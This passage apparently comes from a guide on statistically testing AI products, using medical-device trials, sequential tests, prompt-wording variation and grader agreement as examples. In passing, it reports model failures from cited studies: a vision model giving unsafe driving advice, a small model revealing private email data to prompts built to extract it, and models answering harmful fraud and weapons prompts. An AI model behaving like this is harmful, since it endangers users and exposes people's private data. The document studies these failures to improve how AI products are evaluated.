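The headline figures also leave out 33 participants whose images the program rejected as too poor to judge, ten of whom had the disease. Chen and colleagues recommend recalculating accuracy with every such case counted as wrong, since an image that looks poor may really be a difficult case. Sensitivity then falls to 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, and its lower confidence bound is still above 75%. Another 40 participants had no expert grade. Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the program was wrong about all 40, which gave a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. A language model that declines hard questions needs the same check, with each declined question counted as a wrong answer.

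### Goals, margins and subgroups

A performance goal is a fixed level that a device has to beat. The choice of level can matter more than the statistics. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A floor of 75% is just above the best of these. But the ophthalmologists saw different patients, whose disease may have been harder or easier to spot. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the device and its comparator, such as a clinician or an older device, on the same patients.

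A performance goal protects users only if missing it has consequences. AEYE-DS, another retinal screening program, fell slightly short of its specificity goal when it used two images per eye. According to Innolitics, the justification in the filing was that this "does not involve any risks" because sensitivity was high. That may be medically sound, since a missed case can leave a patient blind while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. But then the maker could have set a lower specificity goal before the trial.

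When a comparator exists, a maker can claim that the new product is not much worse than the old one. This is a non-inferiority claim, and the largest tolerable difference is its margin. Suppose that human staff make severe errors in 2% of billing disputes and the company sets a margin of one percentage point. The null hypothesis is that the service's failure rate is at least one point higher than the staff's, and the company accepts the service if the 95% upper bound on the difference is below one point. If the two are equally good, the test would need about 2,400 disputes handled by each for 80% power. Halving the margin to half a point would raise the number to about 9,700 each.

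A non-inferiority test suits a product that may make more errors but offers another benefit, such as answers at night. The margin is how many extra errors the company will accept for that benefit. If the company compares each new version only with the one before it, five versions that are each one percentage point worse can raise the failure rate from 2% to 7% without any of them failing the test. A fixed upper limit on the failure rate prevents this.

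An average can also hide a group of users whom the product serves badly. Suppose a tenth of the customers write in Spanish, and the service fails in 6% of their conversations and 1.33% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is 1.8%, so the service will probably pass the 2,800-conversation test. About 280 of those conversations will be in Spanish. That is enough to reveal a gap this large, but far too few to show that a good service meets the 2.5% limit for Spanish speakers. To show that, the company needs as many conversations in Spanish as it needed for the whole population.

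The IDx-DR trial also had small subgroups. The researchers found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, so the trial was unlikely to detect a difference for them. The program detected 16 of the 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina, giving a confidence interval of 60.4% to 96.6% for its sensitivity.

Error rates also depend on how subgroup results are combined. If the product has to pass in every group, the type I error stays at 5%, but good products fail more often. With ten groups and 80% power in each, a good product passes all ten only 11% of the time. If the maker may instead advertise whichever groups pass, a product with a true rate of exactly 2.5% in all ten groups has up to a 40% chance of passing in at least one by luck.

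### Repeated tests and early stopping

The 5% limit applies to one test with one decision at the end. Each time a company repeats a failed test, it gets another chance to pass by luck. A service with a true failure rate of 2.5% has up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such tests, and about an even chance with fourteen. If the company reports only the test that the service passed, outsiders can't tell whether it failed others.

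Checking the results as they come in also raises the chance of accepting a service that fails too often. A tester may plan to accept the service after 119 conversations if there are no failures, or otherwise continue to 188 and accept it if there has been only one. If the true failure rate is 2.5%, the chance of acceptance is below 5% under either rule alone but about 7.5% when the tester uses both. It rises to 9.3% if the tester may also continue to 250 conversations and allow two failures.

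Sequential designs let the tester look after every conversation without losing the guarantee. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War. For the billing service it could work as follows:

- The score starts at 1.
- After each conversation without a severe failure, the tester multiplies the score by 0.982/0.975, or about 1.007.
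- After each severe failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.018/0.025, or 0.72.
- The tester accepts the service if the score reaches 20 and turns it down if the score falls to 0.2.

Each multiplier is the probability of the outcome at a failure rate of 1.8% divided by its probability at 2.5%. If the true rate is 2.5%, the score stays the same on average (0.975 × 0.982/0.975 + 0.025 × 0.72 = 1). It then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20. The type I error is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester checks the score. By the same argument in reverse, a service with a true rate of 1.8% passes at least 80% of the time.

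A run of 419 conversations without a failure is enough to pass, and each failure adds about 46 good conversations to that requirement. On average, the test needs roughly 550 conversations if the true failure rate is 0.5%, 2,000 if it is 1.8% and 1,200 if it is 2.5%. But a single test can run well past 2,800, so the company cannot fix its budget in advance.

Reusing old test data is a less obvious kind of repetition. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the maker supported a later version of the eye program with a retrospective study of data from the original trial. This saves a lot of money and compares the versions on the same patients. But each time developers see how a version scored on the same data, they can fit the next one a little more closely to those patients. Chen and colleagues mention adding a small amount of random noise to the test data at each use as a possible remedy, but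 they want more research before device makers rely on it.

Language-model developers also have trouble reusing stored conversations as test data. A stored photograph is the same input for any program, but a stored conversation contains the customer's replies to the old model's answers. Once a new model answers differently, the customer's later replies no longer respond to what the model said. The tester then needs new customers, or something that imitates them.

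### Failures too rare to test for

Advertised rates such as Pieces Technologies' 1 in 100,000 are hard to support. The zero-failure table shows that supporting that rate would take 299,572 summaries with no severe errors. If a clinician took ten minutes to check each one, the work would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 working years. If the clinician found one severe error, the required total would rise to about 474,000 summaries.

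Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

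When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a system that has run without failure has only even odds of running as long again without one. A chatbot with 299 failure-free test conversations has about even odds of getting through the next 299 without a failure. A service with 100,000 conversations a year would handle that many in about a day.

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But an observer with no other evidence would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time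 Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and running 10,000 would take 114 years.

Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini tracked, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

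A company also cannot simply have a second program check the first, because both may miss the same errors. If each missed one error in 1,000 independently, both would miss only one in a million. But in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two language models trained on much the same text may well fail together too.

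Butler and Finelli find an exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing to show that it meets the aviation standard. Language-model services have some of this advantage, because a company can run thousands of test conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. Checking answers is most of the work in testing a language model.

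These limits matter for rare and terrible failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, but not for a claim of 2.5% or even 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that claims about such failures need either strong evidence from outside the test, which is part of what a safety case supplies, or a design that does not depend on extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who need greater reliability must add separate safeguards.

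### Certifying a language model over chosen prompts

Several research groups now apply the binomial bound to language models and call the result certification. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such tests. The programmer describes a distribution of prompts. The software then draws prompts from it at random, sends them to the model, has an automatic judge mark each result, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of good or bad behaviour.

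One example tests whether a model stays safe through a three-turn conversation. The programmer supplies a network of questions designed to draw out harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program picks a question at random, follows links to two more, and puts them to the model in that order. The conversation counts as safe only if the judge passes all three answers.

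Using this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave wrong and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. They also found that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts were designed to extract it.

Both findings are unfavorable to the model, and the method gives stronger evidence of faults than of reliability. A model that fails 90% of the time on plausible driving scenes has a serious fault, whatever mix of scenes real drivers meet. But if a model failed on fewer than 1% of the programmer's prompts, a buyer would learn little about its failure rate in use unless those prompts resembled the buyer's own. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation in sampling from the programmer's distribution, not for the choice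 of that distribution.

The binomial formula is valid only if the sample is representative, the trials are independent, the system is fixed and the grading is correct. In the IDx-DR trial, the researchers could largely meet all four conditions. They recruited patients in settings where doctors would use the program, counted each patient once by taking the worse eye, locked the software and employed expert graders. FDA's rules for such devices, which Innolitics reproduces, forbid manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

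For a language model, all four can fail at once. The maker of a new product has to guess the operational profile. Test conversations often share a template, a customer's history or a retrieved document, so 2,000 of them may hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones, as Zhao warns. Lumos starts each run from the same state and requires that the judge and other outside tools neither remember earlier runs nor change during the test. This makes the draws independent, but it cannot stop a supplier from updating the model after the test.

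Grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If graders wrongly mark one sound conversation in a hundred as a severe failure, a service with a true severe-failure rate of 1.8% will appear to have a rate of 2.8%. Testing more conversations would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure without correcting it.

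## How random output and varied wording affect a test

The binomial formula treats every test conversation as an independent trial. If a tester sends one question to a language model ten times, the ten answers are not independent, because they share whatever makes that question easy or hard. Sending each question once avoids this, but one tidy wording may get a better answer than the hurried versions that customers type. The tester therefore has to decide how many questions to ask, how many times to ask each one, and how to word them.

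### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | Can the tester switch it off? | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes, by setting the temperature to zero | Average over repeated answers |
| Rounding differences on the server | Only if the tester controls the server | Average over runs at busy and quiet times |
| Wording and format | No, unless the product offers fixed choices instead of free text | Average over users' wordings, or bound the failure rate by the worst kind of wording tested |
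| Order of documents or options | Yes, if the product always uses one order | Average over the orders that users will meet |
| Earlier turns | Yes, if the product starts every request afresh | Test whole conversations |

Switching off a source of variation during a test helps only if it is also switched off in the product customers use. For example, a company that tests at temperature zero but sells the service at 0.7 has not tested the configuration its customers use.

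Even at temperature zero, answers can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, and to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the software picks.

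Horace He attributes most of the inconsistency in nearly all language-model services to varying load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). His post, "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", appeared in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The company also published replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size, and used them to get repeatable output from one model, Qwen3-8B. Only the operator of the servers can install such routines, so a company that rents its model from a supplier has to average over the remaining variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated identical prompts with the software always choosing the most likely token. Between 0.2% and 4.9% of the repeats differed in whether the answer was correct.

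Fixing the order of the documents in a prompt makes answers more repeatable but keeps any bias that the order causes. If a model favours whichever policy document comes first, a fixed order will make it favour the same one every time. In *SO-Arena* (2026), 14 of 18 models scored above 0.8 for stability when only the order of the answer options changed. The two most reliable models overall ranked sixth and eighth in performance, so a buyer cannot infer reliability from a high performance score.

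Earlier turns in a conversation can improve or worsen a model's results. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of models that look for the root causes of faults, cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that splitting a task over several turns mainly makes results less consistent. In the study's own tests, however, the weaker of its two models solved 10 to 11 percentage points more cases at least once when it worked as an agent over several turns than when it gave a single reply, and its results were about as inconsistent. A tester therefore has to use conversations as long as the customers'. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes most customer support.

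### What repeated answers are worth

Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts at random and sends each one to the model *K* times. The variance of the measured failure rate is

Var = σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nK*)

where σ_b² is the variance between prompts (how much the chance of failure differs from one prompt to another) and σ_w² is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, the tester needs more prompts.

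The correlation between two answers to the same prompt is *r* = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²). Substituting it into the formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would measure the failure rate equally well:

effective sample size = *nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

With 200 prompts, ten answers to each and *r* = 0.5, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to 2,000/5.5, or about 364, independent trials. The table shows other ways to collect 2,000 answers.

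| Prompts | Answers to each | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 1,429 | 667 | 435 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,053 | 364 | 220 |
| 20 | 100 | 183 | 40 | 22 |

The effective sample size never exceeds *n*/*r*, however many answers the tester collects. For 200 prompts with *r* = 0.5, that limit is 400. One answer to each of many prompts is therefore the best use of a fixed number of answers. But prompts also cost money, especially if an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs *c* times as much as obtaining and grading one more answer, the most economical *K* is about √(*c*(1 − *r*)/*r*). With *c* = 9 and *r* = 0.5, that is three answers per prompt.

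A tester who does not know *r* can calculate the average result for each prompt and treat those *n* averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √*n* gives the standard error, which already accounts for the correlation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an Anthropic report by Miller that uses a method of this kind, clustered standard errors, for related benchmark questions. The billing company could do the same for conversations that come from the same customer or depend on the same policy document.

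### Spread-out and concentrated failures

A service that fails in 2% of conversations might have a 2% chance of failing on every question, or it might fail every time on 2% of questions and never on the rest. In the first case, the correlation *r* is 0, so 2,000 answers to 200 prompts count as 2,000 independent trials and the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. In the second case, *r* is 1, so the same number of answers counts as only 200 trials and the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point.

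A tester who uses too few prompts can miss failures that are concentrated in a few prompts. Fifty prompts with 40 answers each would reveal about 40 failures if the failures were spread out, but if they were concentrated, the tester would have a 36% chance of seeing none. Twelve prompts with ten clean answers each would seem to satisfy the 119-conversation plan for a 2.5% limit. If failures are concentrated, however, those 120 answers count as only twelve trials and support a limit no lower than about 22%.

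A repeatable wrong answer is no better than a variable one for the customer who acts on it. It may be worse, because a customer who asks again gets the same answer and takes it as confirmation. When failures are spread out, only 0.04% of customers who ask twice would get two bad answers, though a customer who gets one good and one bad answer still has to work out which to believe. Repeatable errors help the developer, who can reproduce a fault, repair it and check the repair with a single run.

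Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can make models with quite different failure rates look alike. Broadwater sent four older models 90 prompts on risky subjects such as fraud and weapons, and another model judged the answers. In tests at temperature zero with three answers per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5% of the time.

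The number of repeats cannot explain that gap, because collecting more answers to the same prompts makes the average more precise without pushing it up or down. The two measures also differ in how they score an answer that neither refuses a harmful request nor openly helps with it. The safety score gives it half credit, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. But applying the half-credit rule to Broadwater's 100-answer results gives scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, still well below 0.989 and 0.978. Differences that large are very unlikely to arise by chance in 270 answers, so something else probably changed between the two runs.

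Extra repeats reveal which prompts fail occasionally. The share of prompts with no observed failure fell for all four models, as expected when each prompt has 97 more chances to fail. Broadwater also found that GPT-OSS-20B failed less often at a temperature of 0.8 (about 3%) than at zero (about 8%). Many of its failures at zero were incoherent text, which made up 6.1% of its answers. So a company should not assume that temperature zero, the most repeatable setting, is the safest.

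### The many ways to make one request

Customers with the same question put it in different words. Zhao represents this with a second probability distribution inside the operational profile. The profile gives the share of users who make each request, and the inner distribution gives the share of those users who choose each wording. The failure rate on a request *d* is then

*f*(*d*) = Σ *k*(*w* | *d*) × *g*(*w*)

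where *k*(*w* | *d*) is the share of people making request *d* who use wording *w*, and *g*(*w*) is the failure rate on that wording.

Suppose that 60% of customers who ask about a late fee write a clear sentence, 30% type a few hurried words and 10% paste in part of a bill. The service fails on 0.5% of the clear sentences, 2% of the hurried messages and 12% of the pasted bills. Its overall failure rate on these questions is 0.3% + 0.6% + 1.2% = 2.1%. A tester who uses only clear sentences will measure 0.5%, no matter how many answers they collect.

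A company that draws its test messages at random from real records already has the wordings in the right proportions. Zhao warns against adding a separate allowance for wording in that case, because it would count the same risk twice. A company without records has to produce the variations itself. Zhao suggests looking at how users edit their own messages, or asking people to put a request in their own words.

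Many researchers have a language model write the variations. Faghih and colleagues used one model to reword benchmark questions and two others to check that the meaning had not changed, and human reviewers agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of pairs. But the rewording model had instructions to keep its sentences natural and fluent, so the set probably contains few messages like those a hurried customer would write. Some questions also have no acceptable rewording, including 14 of the 236 in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis.

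The 76-point range that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-13B is now mainly of historical interest. It came from prompts that included worked examples, and it is the gap between the best and worst formats rather than between typical ones.

Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty newer models, most of them small, on at least five wordings of each question. For each model, they counted the questions it answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The median share was 55% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was 20% to 24% on two sets of mathematics problems and a test of software tool use. Adding wordings can raise these shares but not lower them. Yet the models ranked almost the same by their average score over all wordings as by their score on the original wording. Wording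 matters much less for choosing between a strong model and a weak one than for predicting what happens to a particular user.

In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues separated the effects of wording and random sampling. Four models answered each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Repeating a single prompt therefore tends to understate how much answers will vary among users.

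New wordings of old questions are still a poor substitute for new questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) records how 15 models answered 2,365 school science questions in 32 versions, which differed in wording, order of options and number of worked examples. As a measure of how hard a question was for a model, a single version had a reliability of at most 0.65. This figure is the equivalent of *r* above for versions of a question instead of repeated answers. At 0.65, all 32 versions of a question are worth only about 1.5 independent questions.

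Part of the apparent effect of wording comes from grading. A scoring program that looks for the letter B in brackets will mark a right answer wrong if a change of format leads the model to write "the second option" instead. Faghih and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025) and Janeiro and colleagues (2026) for ways to remove such artefacts. In their own study, they used software that recognises equivalent mathematical answers and panels of judges for open questions, and still found that wording mattered. They also graded answers to repeated and reworded questions by the same method, so random grading errors cannot explain why rewording changed more results than repetition did. Grading errors that depend on the wording could still account for some of the difference.

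### Average-case, every-try and worst-case claims

Suppose system A has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, while system B always answers 90% of questions correctly and always fails on the other 10%. Both average 90%. If a user asks each system the same question five times, A has a 59% chance of being right every time, and B has a 90% chance. But A will almost certainly be right at least once, while B's chance of that is still 90%. A therefore suits jobs in which software can check each answer and try again, such as writing code that has to pass a test, and B suits jobs in which the same request recurs and nobody checks the answers.

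Faghih and colleagues define both measures for *k* different wordings. If a model answers a share *A* of a question's wordings correctly, the chance that it answers all *k* correctly is *A*ᵏ, and the chance that it answers at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. The tester then averages each chance over all questions. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores, the two measures gave opposite rankings for 53% of them when *k* was five.

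If a model gets eight of ten wordings right, its every-try rate for five tries (the chance that all five succeed) can be estimated as 0.8⁵, or 33%, but this method overestimates the rate on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five wordings that contain no failure, which is 56 out of 252, or 22%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies an every-try standard to 18 recent models, using 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, arranged in families of four. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the related prompts in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

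Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. An every-try figure therefore means little without the number of tries. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the prompts in a family vary in objects and layout as well as wording. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the exam cannot measure how often models fail in ordinary use. It does show that leading models in late 2026 were still inconsistent on some easy tasks, especially visual ones, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

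Repeated runs can also separate models that score alike on a single run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems of one kind in every run, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs, although the confidence intervals for their first runs overlapped. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* found a similar pattern with two models called Luna and Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model. But the share solved in some runs and not in others was 7% or 8% for Sol, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna.

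A maker needs different evidence depending on which kind of claim it makes.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | Fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a severe failure | A random sample of real requests in users' own words, ideally with one answer to each |
| Every try | For 95% of billing questions, the service answers five different wordings correctly | A random sample of questions, with at least five wordings of each |
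| Worst case | No message can make the service reveal another customer's account | A test of every possible input, or a design that makes the failure impossible |

Random sampling can only give an upper limit on how often leaks happen, so it cannot establish a worst-case claim. A deliberate search for wordings that cause leaks is more likely to find one and refute the claim, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

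A maker that does not know how often users choose each wording can claim an upper limit on the failure rate for a range of mixes, as it can for demands. In the late-fee example, the failure rate could be as high as 12% if every customer pasted in a bill. If the company has good reason to think that at most 20% do, the limit falls to 4% (0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%), assuming everyone else types hurried messages.

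### Why old conversations cannot test a new model

When a company upgrades its model, it can test the new one with the opening messages of old conversations, because customers wrote them before they saw any reply. Later messages respond to the old model's output and may not fit the new model's. For example, "March" makes sense as a reply to "Which month's bill do you mean?" but not to an immediate explanation of the fee.

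The company could keep each old conversation up to a certain point and have the new model write only the next reply. This fairly tests how the new model continues from that point, but not how often it would reach that point. If the old model had misunderstood the customer by its third reply in 10% of conversations, and the new model would do so in only 2%, the test contains five times as many of these conversations as the new model would produce. It also leaves out any new kind of misunderstanding that the new model would cause.

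In principle, the company could correct for this by weighting each old conversation by the probability that the new model would write the recorded replies, divided by the probability that the old model would. These weights become extreme in long conversations. If the new model gives each token 3% less probability than the old one did, a conversation with 1,000 tokens of replies gets a weight of 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in 100 trillion. A few other conversations get enormous weights, so thousands of records may provide no more information than a handful.

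Another language model can play the customer and respond to whatever the new model writes. This is cheap, but simulated customers may be more patient or explain themselves more clearly than real ones. The company can check for this by having the simulated customers talk to the old model, whose failure rate with real customers it already knows. If they meet failures half as often as real customers did, the company should not trust their results for the new model. Even a close match is only partial evidence, because the new model may fail in ways that the old one never did. The company can get the most direct evidence by sending a small share of real conversations to the new model, but this exposes those customers to its mistakes.

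## How open-ended answers are graded

A grader has to decide which test conversations failed, whether the customers are real or simulated. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, because a grader can miss a failure or mark a sound answer as wrong.

### Reference standards in device trials

Testers grade a product's output against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the right answer. The standard may be a biopsy for a suspected tumour, or expert readers' judgement for a retinal photograph. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA asks makers to describe how they established the standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians set it, the maker should report how many there were, their qualifications, the information they saw, the grading protocol, and how much their grades varied.

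FDA also recommends that the people who label the data work without knowing each other's decisions. In its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, FDA adds that the clinicians who set the reference standard should not be the ones whose readings the study measures. Otherwise, a reader could be graded against their own opinion.

Some panels combine their grades by voting, as the three readers in the IDx-DR trial did, while others discuss disputed cases or send them to a senior adjudicator. If three readers each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong in 10%.

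Agreement statistics measure how far graders differ. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 billing conversations and each marks 20 as severe failures, but only 10 conversations are marked by both. They agree on 98% of conversations. Two graders who each picked 20 at random would agree on about 96%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49.

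The failure rate in this example is 1% if both graders must mark an answer as a failure, 2% by either grader's count alone, and 3% if one grader's mark is enough. With a limit of 2.5%, whether the service passes can depend on the rule for combining grades, so the company has to choose that rule before the test.

### When many answers are acceptable

A panel can label a retinal photograph before any program sees it, and testers can use the same label for every later program. A patient's question about ibuprofen has no such label, so graders have to read the replies and grade again for every new version of the product. Fluent writing may sway them, though testers can at least hide who wrote each reply. Garcia and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians did blinded comparisons of radiologists' reports on 246 chest X-rays with reports by Med-PaLM M, a medical AI model.

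| Method | What the graders do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Score each answer on scales such as correctness and completeness | A good average can hide dangerous answers |
| Panel consensus | Agree on whether each answer is acceptable | Costly, and another panel may decide differently |
| Comparison with a median clinician | Decide whether the answer is at least as good as a middling clinician's | Mistakes that most clinicians make can pass |
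| Error count | Mark every false or missing statement | The rate depends on the unit |

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, published in December 2024, shows how a rubric average can hide poor answers. On a five-point scale for correctness, notes written by a model averaged 4.52 and physicians' notes averaged 4.90, but 13 of the 150 ratings for the model's notes were below 4, compared with 2 of 150 for the physicians' notes.

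A system can have a reassuring safety score and still make many errors. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a mean clinical safety score of 4.01 for a system that advises on stroke treatment, compared with 3.70 for a model working alone. The system's mean hallucination rate was 20.6%, and its mean omission rate was 24.5%.

A rubric can support a claim about failure rates if the maker decides beforehand which scores count as failures. A checklist makes grading more consistent by replacing criteria such as "complete" with specific items, such as whether the reply asks which blood pressure tablets the patient takes. But a reply could satisfy every item and still recommend a dangerous dose, so graders also need a way to record errors that nobody anticipated.

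Comparing a product with the median clinician avoids requiring it to be perfect. Several clinicians answer the same questions as the product, and graders compare its answers with theirs. Suppose five clinicians make severe errors in 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10% of their answers. The median is 3% and the average is 4.4%, so a product that makes severe errors in 4% of its answers beats the average but not the median. The choice of clinicians matters as much as the choice of statistic, since a panel of tired junior clinicians sets an easier standard than a panel of specialists.

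The most direct way to support a claim that severe failures stay within a limit is to have a panel decide whether each conversation contains one. Error counts give developers more detail about what went wrong, but they must be carefully converted before they can support the same claim.

### Counting errors in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues counted errors in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the company's product prompts. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, giving 450 notes.

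Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

The researchers divided hallucinations into four types:

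- **Fabrication:** the note contains information that is not in the transcript (82 sentences).
- **Negation:** the note contradicts a clinically relevant fact (56).
- **Contextual:** the note mixes unrelated topics (33).
- **Causality:** the note gives a cause for a condition that the transcript does not support (20).

Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and the doctors judged 84 of these (44%) to be major. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were omitted from the notes, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less likely to be major.

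The same counts give very different rates when the unit changes. The last row below assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster in difficult consultations, in which case fewer notes would contain an error than that assumption implies.

| Unit | Hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per sentence | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.65% | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 0.58% |
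| Per 100 notes | 42 | 19 | 380 | 64 |
| Notes with at least one (estimate) | 35% | 17% | 98% | 47% |

A company could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its sentences are free of major hallucinations, even though about one note in six contains one. Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note is closer to what they need to know. The omission rate counts greetings and small talk in its denominator, so a chattier consultation lowers the rate without making the note more complete.

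The 1.47% figure pools results from good and bad prompts, and apparently also from notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, so it does not describe any one product. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about how products built on late-2026 models perform.

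The best prompts did much better. One produced three hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, but with so few notes, the true rate of notes with major omissions could still be as high as about 11%. The researchers had also refined the prompts over several rounds on the same transcripts, so the prompts might do less well on new consultations.

Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as better than human, citing an earlier study, with different graders, that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so which notes were better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

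According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without the unit and the definition of an error, a buyer cannot tell how much of that range reflects real differences between products. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Correcting an LLM judge's mistakes

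Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they graded. At that price, two graders for each of 10,000 notes would cost £100,000, not including the cost of a senior clinician to settle disagreements. The researchers call human grading on this scale unsustainable and suggest using an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, while clinicians check a sample of its grades.

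A judge's raw failure count can be badly wrong. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) correct for this by measuring two rates on outputs that people have graded. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound outputs that it flags.

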